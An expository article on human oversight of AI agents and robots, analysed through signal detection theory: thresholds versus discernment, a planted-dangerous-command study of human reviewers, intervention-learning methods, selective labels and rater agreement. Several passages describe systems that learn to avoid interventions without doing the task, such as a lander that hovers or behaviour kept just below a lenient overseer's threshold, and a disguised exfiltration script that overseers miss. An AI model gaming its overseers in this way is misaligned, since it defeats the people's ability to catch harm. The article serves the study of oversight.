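The two overseers have identical values. The second catches so little because their impressions are weak evidence. Many acceptable cases look as alarming to them as bad ones do, so few impressions are strong enough to justify stepping in. A developer who looked at these rates might mistakenly think that the second overseer cared less about harm.

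Measuring c would not correct the mistake. *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* gives the best c as the logarithm of the required likelihood ratio divided by d′. This is 0.55 for one overseer and 1.10 for the other, so the second looks twice as reluctant to intervene. To compare their values, the developer would have to compare the likelihood ratios at their thresholds, which are both 3.

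A less discerning overseer does not always intervene less. If a miss is 18 times as bad as a false alarm, the required likelihood ratio falls from 3 to 0.5, and the less discerning overseer intervenes more.

| Cost of a miss, relative to a false alarm | d′ | Bad cases stopped | Acceptable cases stopped | All cases stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1 | 27% | 5.5% | 8% |
| 3 times | 2 | 67% | 6.1% | 12% |
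| 3 times | 4 | 96% | 1.1% | 11% |
| 18 times | 1 | 88% | 58% | 61% |
| 18 times | 2 | 91% | 26% | 32% |
| 18 times | 4 | 99% | 3.4% | 13% |

An overseer who dreads missing a bad case and can't tell good cases from bad ones well has to stop almost anything that might be bad. As discernment improves, the intervention rate approaches the true share of bad cases, 10%, from above or below.

Asking both overseers to intervene equally often, for the sake of fairness, can make the results slightly worse. In the first example, if the less discerning overseer went from 8% to 12%, they would catch about 10 more bad cases in every 1,000 but stop about 35 more acceptable ones. If a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, the added false alarms slightly outweigh the added catches. An overseer with a d′ of 1 who chose this rate freely would be treating a miss as about four times as bad as a false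 alarm, so in this case equal rates would indicate that the two overseers weigh misses differently.

Overseers don't work through these formulas before pressing a stop button, and they can be wrong about p or their own discernment. An overseer who is overconfident in their judgment may set a poor threshold despite having the right values. But costs do seem to matter in practice. *Keeping an Eye on AI (2026)*, a framework for human oversight, includes the perceived costs of errors and interventions among the influences on how overseers interpret what they see.

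### Radiologists who diagnose more and miss more

Radiologists sometimes disagree about the same X-ray. The president of the Radiological Society of North America raised this problem in 1949, and according to Stanislaw and Todorov, it was unexplained until researchers found that radiologists disagreed partly because they used different thresholds. Radiologists were then told to read all the images with a low threshold first, and to re-examine the positive ones with a high threshold.

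Thresholds explain only part of why overseers intervene at different rates. In *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2021) studied 5.5 million chest X-rays from US Veterans Health Administration emergency departments. They asked whether some radiologists diagnose pneumonia more often than others because of their preferences or their skill, meaning how accurately they read the images.

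Chan and colleagues first had to rule out differences between the radiologists' patients. In these departments, the next X-ray typically goes to whichever radiologist is available, so among radiologists working at the same place and at similar times, the assignment of patients should be close to random. Economists call this quasi-random assignment. The researchers tested it against 77 characteristics of the patients and their X-ray orders. They found small imbalances across all 104 hospital stations and negligible ones in a subset of 44 stations, which they used to check their results.

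They also needed to know who really had pneumonia. They counted a miss when a patient went home without a diagnosis and came back with pneumonia within ten days. They had no such way to identify false alarms, because once a patient has taken antibiotics, it is often impossible to tell whether the patient had pneumonia. Similarly, when an overseer stops an AI agent's action, developers often can't tell whether it needed to be stopped.

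Moving a patient from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th would raise the chance of a diagnosis from 8.9% to 12.3%. The miss rate, here the share of all patients who go home with undiagnosed pneumonia, ranged from 0.2% to 1.8% between the same percentiles.

Chan and colleagues found that radiologists who diagnosed more also missed more. The relationship was even stronger in the 44 stations with the best evidence of random assignment. If radiologists differed only in their thresholds, they would all be on the same ROC curve, and those who diagnosed more would have a lower miss rate, or at worst the same rate if all their extra diagnoses were false alarms. The radiologists must therefore differ in skill, and the less skilled ones must tend to diagnose more. Even among radiologists with the same diagnosis rate, miss rates differed by 0.7 percentage points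 between the 10th and 90th percentiles.

The two overseers who treat a miss as 18 times as bad as a false alarm show the same pattern. The one with a d′ of 1 stops 61% of cases and still lets through bad cases equal to 1.2% of the total, while the one with a d′ of 2 stops 32% and lets through 0.9%. But this comparison can't reveal every difference in discernment. When a miss is only three times as bad as a false alarm, the less discerning overseer intervenes less and misses more, which is also what happens when an overseer is merely more lenient. Without assumptions about the shape of the curves, a developer could not tell whether the overseer was less discerning or only more lenient.

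To estimate how much skill matters, Chan and colleagues fitted a model in which each radiologist sees a noisy signal of the patient's condition and chooses the best threshold for their skill and preferences. The average radiologist's signal had a correlation of 0.85 with the patient's true condition, ranging from 0.76 at the 10th percentile of skill to 0.93 at the 90th. On average, radiologists treated a miss as 6.71 times as bad as a false alarm. This ratio varied fairly little, from 5.60 at the 10th percentile to 7.91 at the 90th.

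In the model, giving everyone the same skill would reduce the variation in diagnosis rates by 39% and the variation in miss rates by 78%. Giving everyone the same preferences would reduce the variation in diagnosis rates by 29% and have no significant effect on the variation in miss rates. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, including its bell curves. The finding that people with higher diagnosis rates also miss more requires close to random assignment, but not the bell curves.

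An analyst who assumes that radiologists differ only in their thresholds can draw badly wrong conclusions from such data. The standard method would treat which radiologist a patient gets as a natural experiment in diagnosing more patients. Here it would imply that diagnosing pneumonia, and so prescribing antibiotics, makes patients more likely to return with pneumonia. Chan and colleagues calculated that imposing even the best single threshold on all radiologists would make outcomes slightly worse overall, because it would reduce false alarms but increase misses, which are more harmful. Adjusting each radiologist's threshold to their skill would help only a little. Improving skill would help much more, and so would combining the signals of two radiologists, which could close up to 35% of the gap between current results and perfect diagnosis.

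"Skill" in this study also covers effort, and the more accurate radiologists spent longer on their reports. "Preferences" could also include radiologists' mistaken beliefs about their own accuracy. A developer who found a similar pattern among overseers would know that some were less discerning, but would still have to find out whether they lacked knowledge, time or interest.

A much smaller study, *Observable Classification Patterns and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Parotid Ultrasound*, suggests the same thing. Six examiners judged whether growths in a salivary gland were malignant, and their d′ ranged from 0.83 to 2.52. The two with the lowest d′ were the only two who leaned towards calling a growth malignant. With only six examiners, this could easily be a coincidence.

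### A dangerous command among ordinary ones

Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, published in August 2026, shows how hard it is to interpret a hit rate without a false-alarm rate. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study, worked with Claude Code and approved or refused its permission requests. Once in each session, the experimenters replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

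Of the testers, 143, or 13.6%, refused the command. Anthropic's automated check, auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved and allowed six that they had refused. The testers' refusal rate fell over a session, from about 17% to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The setting probably made the testers less careful than they would have been at work. They were using an environment built for the study, with none of their own code or their employer's data at risk. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not that the evaluation was about safety, and may have thought their job was to get through the coding tasks.

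Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because evidence that people are poor at reviewing commands supports its decision to make auto mode the default. It published the experiment in its announcement of that decision, which also promotes the longer unattended runs that auto mode makes possible. This interest doesn't cast doubt on the count of 143, but it is a reason for caution in applying the count to people who review commands attentively in their own projects.

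The announcement reports that, among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users mostly choose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

### Leniency or inattention?

A tester who approved the dangerous command may have been lenient, reading it and deciding to let it through, or inattentive, clicking without reading it. A hit rate of 13.6% could reflect very different combinations of discernment and threshold, depending on how many harmless commands the testers refused, which Anthropic did not report.

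| If testers refused this share of harmless commands | their d′ would be about |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.0 |
| 3% | 0.8 |
| 13.6% | 0 |

In the first row, the testers can tell dangerous commands from harmless ones fairly well but almost never refuse anything. In the last row, they refuse at random. The middle row uses the refusal rate from ordinary use of Claude Code, which may not apply to paid testers.

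The first row is more plausible than it looks. Suppose a tester with a d′ of 2 expects one command in 50 to be dangerous and, because nothing real is at stake, considers a miss no worse than a false alarm. Under the cost rule, this tester should refuse only when the likelihood ratio exceeds 49, and would catch 17% of the dangerous commands. If a long run of harmless requests then convinced the tester that only one command in 200 was dangerous, the share caught would drop to 5%. These assumptions are invented, but they show that the whole decline could happen without any loss of discernment.

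Factory inspectors, for example, often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. Stanislaw and Todorov report that this usually happens because the inspectors' threshold for calling an item faulty changes. They add that remedies based on this finding would fail if the inspectors were instead getting worse at spotting faults.

The testers' false-alarm rate at different points in the session would help show whether their threshold or their discernment changed. Suppose they refused 3% of harmless commands early on. If they still refused 3% after 50 requests, their d′ would have fallen from about 0.9 to 0.2, meaning they had become much worse at telling harmful commands from harmless ones. If the rate had fallen to 0.5%, their d′ would be unchanged and only their threshold would have risen.

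Even then, a higher threshold would not prove that the testers chose it deliberately. Someone who approves most requests without reading them will refuse fewer dangerous commands and fewer harmless ones, which looks much like leniency in these calculations. Recording how long each request stayed on the screen, and asking testers afterwards what the command would have done, would help distinguish the two. A tester who approved a request within half a second and can't describe the command was almost certainly not making a lenient judgment.

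Planting several commands of different seriousness would also help. A lenient but attentive tester should let the milder ones through and stop the worst, whereas someone who isn't reading will miss both kinds about equally often. With several commands per person, the experimenters could compare individuals. Each tester saw only one, so 13.6% could mean that about one tester in seven was always careful, or that every tester was careful about one time in seven. The early and late figures also come from different people. If fast, careless testers were more likely to reach a fiftieth request, part of the decline would reflect which testers remained rather than a change in their behavior.

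Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports both kinds of error for an earlier version of its automated check. A quick first stage blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower second stage reconsidered whatever the first had flagged, and together they blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of dangerous ones. d′ is about 2.9 for the first stage and 3.6 for the two together, so the second stage made the check more discerning as well as more lenient, although the miss rates alone would suggest that it made the check worse. These d′ values are rough because the miss rates come from only 52 real actions. Anthropic writes that for someone who carefully approves every action by hand, switching to this version was "arguably a regression". The experiment with planted commands can't settle that comparison, because it did not identify which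 testers were reviewing carefully.

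## What it means when an overseer does not step in

Overseers let most cases pass, so anyone who trains or evaluates a system on intervention records has to decide how to interpret the cases without an intervention. A developer could count them all as approvals, ignore them, or try to estimate how informative each one is. How informative they are depends on the overseer's threshold, because an overseer who stops almost nothing lets through many cases that others would stop.

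### The same silence from three overseers

Suppose again that the strict, middling and lenient overseers watch cases whose seriousness follows the standard normal distribution, and that they make no errors. Before the developer knows what an overseer did, the best guess for the seriousness of a case is the average, 0. If overseer j lets the case go, its seriousness must be below cⱼ. If overseer j intervenes, it must be above. The averages of these two parts of the bell curve are

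average seriousness after no intervention = −φ(cⱼ) / Φ(cⱼ)

average seriousness after an intervention = φ(cⱼ) / (1 − Φ(cⱼ)),

where φ (a lower-case phi) is the height of the standard normal curve. The last column of the table supposes that the developer regards everything above 1 as harmful, which is true of 15.9% of all cases.

| Overseer | Average seriousness after an intervention | Average seriousness after no intervention | Chance that a case is harmful after no intervention |
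|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (threshold 0) | 0.80 | −0.80 | 0% |
| Middling (threshold 1) | 1.53 | −0.29 | 0% |
| Lenient (threshold 2) | 2.37 | −0.06 | 13.9% |

A stop by the lenient overseer is strong evidence that something was badly wrong, but the same overseer's silence lowers the chance of harm only from 15.9% to 13.9%. The strict overseer's stops and silences are equally informative about how serious any problem was.

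If harm began at 2 instead of 1, any case that either the lenient or the strict overseer let pass would be acceptable, but fewer than one in 20 of the strict overseer's stops would involve any harm. A developer therefore needs to know both the overseer's threshold and where harm begins.

Many cases without an intervention can also be strong evidence together, even if each is weak evidence alone. If the lenient overseer watches 1,000 cases of a new system and never steps in, the developer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of the system's cases have a seriousness above 2, compared with 2.3% for the old system. If seriousness still follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the new system's average must be below about −0.75, which would be a large improvement.

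All this assumes that the overseer looks at every case. Suppose the strict overseer looks at only a random half and lets the rest through unseen. The cases this overseer lets through then have an average seriousness of −0.27, nearly the same as for the middling overseer. The developer could not tell the two overseers apart from those cases, but could do so from the stopped cases, because the strict overseer's stops still average 0.80.

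In some systems, the robot decides when to involve the overseer, so the overseer's silence is not a judgment of the robot's actions. *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna et al., 2021) describes a robot that asks for help when the predicted difference between its action and its supervisor's exceeds a threshold. The supervisor may be doing other work until the robot asks. Hoque and colleagues chose this design partly because methods that leave the decision to the human assume constant monitoring, which may be impractical for large numbers of robots.

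### Three early ways to treat silence

The first methods for learning from takeovers made no use of the times when the overseer did not step in. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) adapted an older method, DAgger, in which an expert without full control supplies the correct action for situations the learner gets into. Kelly and colleagues were concerned that the lack of full control made driving less safe and the expert's answers worse, so they let the expert take over instead.

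HG-DAgger trains the system only on what the expert did while in control. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) point out in *Expert Intervention Learning* that a car trained this way may learn to recover from the edge of the track without learning to stay away from it. The problem would probably be worse with a lenient expert, because the corrections would all begin in bad positions.

Spencer and colleagues counted a lack of intervention as approval. Their method gives each action a cost, which must stay at or below a limit, B, whenever the expert lets the car drive. The 15 steps before a takeover must have costs above B. The method also trains the car to imitate the expert's recovery.

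They tested this on a one-tenth-scale car with a human expert. On a sharp right turn, their method needed 311 steps of expert control before the car consistently avoided collisions. HG-DAgger needed only 223, but its steering was about 60% jerkier. HG-DAgger had learned mostly from sudden recoveries, whereas their method had also learned from the smooth stretches when the expert did nothing.

In simulation, Spencer and colleagues varied the expert's threshold. A very strict expert did so much of the driving that the car saw too little variety, and a very lenient one gave too little feedback for the car to learn. An intermediate threshold worked best. The paper's only other study of expert quality used a neural network as the expert in a driving game. The network gave very different scores to situations that looked alike, and this inconsistency limited how well the learner could do.

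Spencer and colleagues set B to 0 and write that its exact value is irrelevant. This is reasonable with one expert, because the method can shift its cost scale to fit. But if the middling and lenient overseers both supply data, they conflict over a case with a seriousness of 1.5, whose cost must be above B to fit one overseer and below B to fit the other. Spencer and colleagues left differences between experts to future work.

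RLIF, a method by Luo and colleagues, penalises only the step before an intervention. Every other step earns the highest reward, so the method treats excellent and barely tolerable actions as equally good if the overseer lets them through. RLIF doesn't require the expert's corrections to be good, but it does assume that experts are more likely to intervene when the system acts badly. In Luo and colleagues' simulations, it performed two to three times as well on average as the best variants of DAgger.

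### MILE: one threshold for everyone

Korkmaz and Bıyık tried to extract more from silence by modelling the decision to intervene. If A is how much better the person's own action would be than the one they expect from the robot, the probability of an intervention in MILE is

P(intervention) = Φ((A − c) / σ).

Here c is the cost of stepping in, and σ works as in the threshold model. The full formula averages over the actions the person might take. During training, the method predicts this probability at every step and is penalized more the further its prediction is from what the person does. If it predicts a 90% chance of intervention and the person does nothing, the penalty is −ln(0.1), or 2.3. If it predicts 10%, the penalty is only 0.1.

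The method can reduce the penalty for an unexpected silence by revising its estimate of what the person would have done, so that the robot's behaviour looks better by comparison, or its estimate of what the person expected the robot to do. It can't infer that this particular person is reluctant to intervene, because c, which represents that reluctance, is fixed in advance. Korkmaz and Bıyık chose one value of c for each task, such as 3 for a simulated lunar lander and 70 for a real robot arm, and used it for every user. If a user were much more reluctant than that value implies, the method would tend to treat their silence as satisfaction with the robot.

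Korkmaz and Bıyık tested the model on ten people aged 20 to 28, who supervised a robot arm as it tried to fit an octagonal block through a hole in a box. The participants first watched three of the robot's attempts. They could then take over whenever they liked, and they intervened about 30–40% of the time. MILE predicted their interventions better than both a neural network trained on earlier rounds and a rule that always predicts no intervention.

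The results are averages over the ten participants, so they show that one value of c can work tolerably well for a small group, but not how much the participants differed. A developer could instead estimate a separate c for each person, as rater models estimate each examiner's severity.

Korkmaz and Bıyık mention two other limitations of their model. It accounts only for the current situation, although people may wait to see whether the robot recovers. It also assumes that people accurately predict what the robot will do, but an overseer who trusts a robot too much may stay silent because they wrongly expect a good action.

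### When a system can avoid interventions without doing its job

A system that learns only to avoid interventions may find an easy way to do so without completing its task. When Pronovost and colleagues used RLIF to train their simulated lander, whose overseer stops fast descents near the ground, the lander learned to stay in the air.

Pronovost and colleagues explain the problem geometrically. They describe a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, by how often it leads to each combination of situation and action. The possible descriptions form a polytope, a flat-sided solid that usually has many more than three dimensions. The expected number of interventions changes at a constant rate along any straight line through this solid, so the policies with the fewest expected interventions occupy one of its faces, which can be anything from a single corner to a large side.

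If the overseer stops every departure from the best behaviour, the face of policies that avoid interventions is a single corner, and avoiding interventions is the same as doing the task well. The face is huge and includes many useless policies if the overseer stops only one particular mistake. Pronovost and colleagues call interventions informative if all the policies on the face do about equally well at the real task. On a large face, RLIF does not favour a policy that lands over one that hovers.

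Their own method, RIFT, starts from a policy that already has some idea of the task, for example from imitating human demonstrations. It then minimises

intervention rate + ω × distance from the starting policy,

where ω (omega) is a small number, 0.001 for the lander. RIFT therefore looks for a policy that avoids interventions and otherwise changes as little as possible. Pronovost and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the best solution never has a higher intervention rate than the starting policy. They also prove that no rule for choosing a policy from the face can be right for every task, so RIFT's success depends on the starting policy.

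In the main experiments, a simulated overseer stopped the system whenever its action was worse than the best one by more than a set margin. A larger margin made the overseer more lenient, and the lander experiments used margins of 1, 3 and 5. RIFT consistently did better than RLIF, with the greatest advantage when overseers were lenient and starting policies were good. Pronovost and colleagues also measured how often the lander succeeded when the overseer was slow or unreliable.

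| Simulated overseer | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 62% | 99% |
| Stops 20 steps late | 35% | 99% |
| Stops 64 steps late | 2% | 99% |
| No random errors | 66% | 99% |
| Misses 80% of the steps that call for a stop | 31% | 99% |
| Misses 99% of the steps that call for a stop | 20% | 95% |
| Stops about 90% of full-length runs for no reason | 67% | 91% |
| Stops about 99% of full-length runs for no reason | 59% | 61% |

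RLIF's results varied between training runs, with margins of error of around 20 percentage points in most rows, so small differences in its column mean little.

More data can make up for an overseer who misses bad steps at random, but not for one who is lenient. An overseer who randomly misses 80% of bad steps still penalises every kind of bad step one time in five, so with enough data a system can learn to avoid them all. A lenient overseer never penalises the milder kinds, however long they watch, so the system can't learn from that overseer to avoid them.

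Training a system to avoid an overseer's stops can produce many cases just below that overseer's threshold. Suppose a developer trains a system solely to avoid the lenient overseer's stops, and every case ends up with a seriousness of 1.9. The lenient overseer would never intervene, although every case would be worse than 97% of the old system's cases. The middling overseer would stop every case. The earlier inference from 1,000 cases without an intervention would fail here because it assumed that seriousness still followed the same bell curve.

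The starting policy can supply some of what the lenient overseer leaves out, but not necessarily all of it. In one experiment, the overseer stopped the lander only for problems with its horizontal movement. RIFT usually landed, but some of its landers crashed into the ground, which this overseer never penalised. In another, Pronovost and colleagues trained the starting policy only on interventions. That policy succeeded almost half the time, and RIFT hardly changed its success rate. A developer whose overseers are mostly lenient therefore needs other information, such as demonstrations, a measure of whether the task succeeded, or corrections from a stricter overseer.

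No people took part in these experiments. The simulated overseers mostly applied a fixed rule to single actions, and people may not intervene that way.

### People intervene when progress stalls

In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people, all familiar with controlling robots remotely, as each supervised a simulated robot arm while it learned three tasks. The 24 training runs contained about 200,000 steps. The researchers had also trained a strong reference policy for each task, which let them estimate how good any situation or action was.

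Teegavarapu and colleagues measured the robot's progress over the steps before people took over and found that it had typically levelled off or reversed. This was true for every participant and every task. The robot's actions at the moment of takeover looked almost the same as at other times, which suggests that people weren't intervening because of single bad actions.

They then built a model in which a person is likely to intervene when progress over the last k steps falls below a threshold. The model did better on held-out data than a rule based on single actions, but it was still often wrong.

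| Model | Share of predicted interventions that were real | Share of real interventions predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Random, at people's actual rate | 8% | 8% |
| Single bad actions | 11% | 45% |
| Lack of progress | 18% | 61% |

Teegavarapu and colleagues chose one value of k and one threshold for all eight participants and all three tasks, instead of fitting the model to each person, so that it would carry over to new tasks. Some of the model's errors may therefore come from differences between people, but they did not estimate how large those differences are.

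A threshold model can accommodate the finding if it treats a stretch of behaviour, rather than a single action, as a case and measures the case's seriousness by the lack of progress over that stretch. But overseers can then differ in patience as well as severity. Someone who judges the robot by its last 30 steps will often step in later than someone who judges it by its last 10, even if both expect the same rate of progress. A developer who looked only at the timing might mistake the more patient person for a more lenient one.

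Silence just before a takeover also becomes harder to interpret. If an overseer watches a robot fumble for 20 steps and then takes over, the overseer was still deciding during the first 19 steps, not approving them. Spencer and colleagues allowed for something like this when they marked the last 15 steps before a takeover as bad. RLIF penalises only the last step, which may be no worse than the others, so the learning algorithm has to infer that the trouble began earlier. When four people supervised RLIF on two simulated tasks, it failed to learn within the 8,000 to 12,000 steps available.

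The participants' corrections were often poor. After an average corrective action, the robot needed about 3.2 times as many steps to finish as after the best action, compared with 1.9 times for actions from people's full demonstrations. In 83% of takeovers, the robot advanced more slowly than it would have under the reference policy, and in 30% it moved further from its goal. These results support Luo and colleagues' view that noticing a mistake is easier than correcting it, and cast doubt on training methods that treat everything an expert does during a takeover as good.

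The controls may have been part of the problem, since participants steered the arm with a 3D mouse while watching two camera views on a screen. They may also have been trying a different solution, such as grasping an object from the other side, which could look bad by the reference policy's standards.

The study is small, and all the participants were used to operating robots. Teegavarapu and colleagues trained them in a protocol for intervening, and describe them as stepping in when the robot was unsuccessful or making too little progress. If the participants were told to do this, the main finding would partly reflect their instructions. The finding may also not apply to software agents, whose users often approve or refuse one command at a time. A command to delete a database can be a disaster even if the agent was making good progress before it.

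### What an intervention hides

When an overseer does step in, the developer instead loses information about what the action would have done. For example, if a user stops a coding agent from deleting a folder that probably has a backup, nobody can tell from the agent's run whether the deletion would have done any harm.

Pronovost and colleagues ran into a version of this problem in training. When an overseer stops a run, the record ends there, and if the learning algorithm treats the stop as the natural end of the task, it assigns no value to anything that could have followed. In one test, the lander learned to avoid interventions even though they carried no penalty, because a stopped run earned no further reward. Its success rate collapsed. They therefore treated a stop as a gap in the record and had the algorithm estimate what would have come next. Needless stops also harmed RIFT more than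 missed ones, because each one removed the rest of the run from its data.

Researchers who study human decisions call this the selective labels problem. Past decisions determine which outcomes we can observe, so the observed outcomes are not a fair sample. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues faced this problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), which compares an algorithm with judges who decide whether defendants await trial in jail. A judge is supposed to predict what a defendant would do if released, but the data on whether defendants committed crimes cover only those whom judges released.

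A judge may jail a defendant because of something in court that the records omit, so an analyst who fills in the missing outcomes by assuming that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records may be wrong. Similarly, a user might refuse a deletion because they know that the backup failed last night. If the log doesn't contain that fact, the refused deletion looks just like many harmless ones that other users approved.

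The outcomes a developer can observe depend on the overseer's threshold. If the strict overseer makes no errors, the developer sees outcomes only for cases below 0. The lenient overseer lets everything below 2 go ahead, so the developer also sees outcomes for many moderately serious cases. A lenient overseer's silence may be weak evidence about a case, but the developer can see how the case ended.

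### Contraction: using the most lenient overseer's cases

*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) describes a method called contraction, which uses differences in leniency among human decision-makers to compare them with an algorithm, even if they act on information that is missing from the data.

Suppose a developer uses contraction to test whether an automated check would do better than the middling overseer. Each overseer gets 1,000 randomly assigned cases, and their judgments have noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The lenient overseer stops 37 cases and the middling overseer stops 186.

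1. Take the 963 cases that the lenient overseer let through. The developer knows how all of these turned out.
2. Have the automated check rank them by risk, and remove the 149 riskiest. Together with the 37 that the lenient overseer stopped, this makes 186, the same number as the middling overseer stopped.
3. Count how many of the remaining 814 cases ended in harm, and divide by 1,000.
4. Compare this with the share of the middling overseer's 1,000 cases that got through and ended in harm.

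If 10 of the 814 cases that the check would let through ended in harm, compared with 15 of the 814 that the middling overseer let through, the check would have prevented more harm with the same number of stops. The developer can make this comparison without guessing what would have happened in a case that somebody stopped.

The comparison depends on several conditions:

- Cases must reach the overseers at random, or nearly so. If the lenient overseer works nights, when the jobs are riskier, the check will look worse than it is.
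- Overseers must differ in leniency. If all of them stopped 186 cases, there would be no extra outcomes to use.
- The check must stop at least as many cases as the most lenient overseer. The method can't evaluate a check that would stop only 20 cases in 1,000, because the developer doesn't know how the other 17 would have ended.
- The most lenient overseer must have handled enough cases. Harm is often rare, and a difference between 10 and 15 harmful outcomes could easily be due to chance.
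- The outcome must be a clear yes or no, and the developer must be able to observe it. A subtle bug may cause damage only months later.

The result applies to the automated check combined with the lenient overseer, who had already stopped 37 cases. To treat it as a result for the check alone, the developer has to assume that the check would have stopped those cases too, or at least others that were equally harmful.

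Random assignment is probably the hardest condition to meet. A court may assign cases to judges more or less at random, but users of a coding agent choose their own tasks. A careful user with important data may well refuse more commands and also give the agent riskier work. Contraction would be easier to apply in a company that sends its agents' requests to a shared team of reviewers.

Even with random assignment, every overseer may block some cases. If they all refuse to let an agent delete a live customer database, a developer has no outcomes from which to estimate the harm. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* suggests that when experts consistently make the same decision about a certain kind of case, the developer can use that decision as a substitute for the missing outcome. This is sensible for a customer database, but it would also preserve any mistake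 that all the experts share.

Statisticians are still improving these methods. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) discusses newer work by Ben-Michael and colleagues, who clarified the shortcuts people use to evaluate systems under selective labels and demonstrated more rigorous estimates in criminal justice.

Unlike courts, developers of software agents can sometimes run a refused command in an isolated copy of the user's system to see what it would have done. They could also check whether the folder had a backup. This would tell them whether the stop was a false alarm without letting a dangerous action go ahead. Testing in a copy works less well for actions that affect other people, such as sending an e-mail, because the copy can't show how the recipient would have reacted.

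## Agreement between overseers and what it measures

Before relying on overseers' interventions, a developer may want to check whether the overseers agree. This is usually done by showing several of them the same cases, such as recordings of a robot or a list of proposed commands, and measuring how often they make the same decision. But overseers who rank the cases identically can still disagree about when to intervene because their thresholds differ, and overseers who share a blind spot can all make the same mistake.

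### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

Percent agreement is the share of cases in which two overseers do the same thing. It can be high even when their decisions are unrelated. Two people who each press the stop button at random in 2% of cases will agree 96% of the time, because both usually do nothing.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each overseer intervenes, then

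κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose the strict and middling overseers judge the same 1,000 cases without error.

| | Middling intervenes | Middling does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict intervenes | 159 | 341 | 500 |
| Strict does not | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| Total | 159 | 841 | 1,000 |

The two overseers agree on 159 + 500 = 659 cases, so pₒ is 0.659. By chance, they would both intervene in 0.5 × 0.159 of cases and both hold back in 0.5 × 0.841, which makes pₑ 0.5. Kappa is therefore (0.659 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 0.32. Most researchers would call that poor, although the overseers agree on which cases are worse.

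Krippendorff's alpha compares disagreements instead:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement.

Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of overseers, with graded ratings and with missing data. Its expected disagreement is how often two judgments drawn at random from everyone's combined judgments would differ. This treats all overseers as having the same intervention rate, whereas Cohen's kappa lets each have their own (Banerjee, 1999, *Beyond kappa*), so alpha penalises a difference in severity more heavily. The strict and lenient overseers together intervene in 26% of their judgments, which gives an expected disagreement of 39%. They actually disagree in 48% of cases, so alpha is negative.

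| Pair (no noise) | Percent agreement | Kappa | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict and middling | 66% | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Middling and lenient | 86% | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Strict and lenient | 52% | 0.05 | −0.24 |

Researchers often take a negative alpha to mean that raters judge in opposite directions. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI-written replies to mental health prompts on eight five-point scales. On the scale for how clearly a reply set out the AI's limits, alpha was −0.203. One psychiatrist gave 332 replies a 2, while another spread their ratings over 3, 4 and 5. Jafari and colleagues write that when one rater scored high, the others systematically scored low.

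They also report an intraclass correlation of 0.087 on this scale, which points to a different explanation. This correlation is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the replies. It is very low, but it would be negative if the psychiatrists had, on average, ranked the replies in opposite orders. A large difference in severity and slight agreement on the order would explain both numbers. Interviews suggested that the psychiatrists held different clinical philosophies, so the difference in severity probably did not come from carelessness.

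### The same overseers, different cases

Agreement also depends on the mix of cases, even if all overseers have the same threshold. In *Diversity of Decision-Making Models and the Measurement of Interrater Agreement*, Uebersax (1987) calculated kappa for pairs of diagnosticians who each recognise 80% of ill patients and 80% of healthy ones, with independent errors. Kappa is 0.36 if half the patients are ill, but 0.17 if one in ten is. If an AI agent seldom does anything harmful, a low kappa may therefore be weak evidence about its overseers.

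Uebersax also considered a situation in which 80% of cases are unmistakable and diagnosticians guess at the rest. Kappa is then 0.80, however common the illness is. Many combinations of case mix and decision process produce the same kappa, so he concluded that nobody can infer the quality of the diagnoses from kappa alone.

AI raters have the same problem. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), two language models scored messages from group discussions. On some scales, the models usually gave a message exactly the same score, yet the intraclass correlation was relatively low because scores varied little between messages, nearly all of which received the same one.

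### Agreeing and being wrong

Suppose three overseers all have a threshold of 1 and perceive nearly every command accurately. Of 1,000 commands, 159 are above the threshold, but 60 of those send customer data to an outside server through a script that looks like a routine update. All three overseers misread the script in the same way. They stop the same 99 commands and agree about all 1,000, so percent agreement, kappa and alpha are all perfect. But they have missed 38% of the commands they would have wanted to stop.

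A shared mistake can also distort the evaluation of an automated check. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which human labels are right 90% of the time. A check that is always right scores 90% against these labels, but so can a check that is right only 80% of the time, if it repeats every human mistake and adds an equal number of its own. The paper also proves that when a correct answer exists but nobody has recorded it, no panel size guarantees the score that the check would get against the correct answers.

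In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, Kishore (2026) built such a mistake into simulated data. Three simulated language models scored 120 written requests and favored longer ones more than the simulated human raters did. The models' combined scores agreed with individual humans at least as well as the humans agreed with one another. Kishore found the bias only by checking whether the difference between the models' scores and the humans' grew with length.

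### Separating order from threshold

Raters can disagree because they place the boundary between categories differently, or for other reasons. Kappa reflects both kinds of disagreement, as Hutchinson (1993) argues in *Kappa muddles together two sources of disagreement*. He recommends the tetrachoric correlation, which reflects only the second kind.

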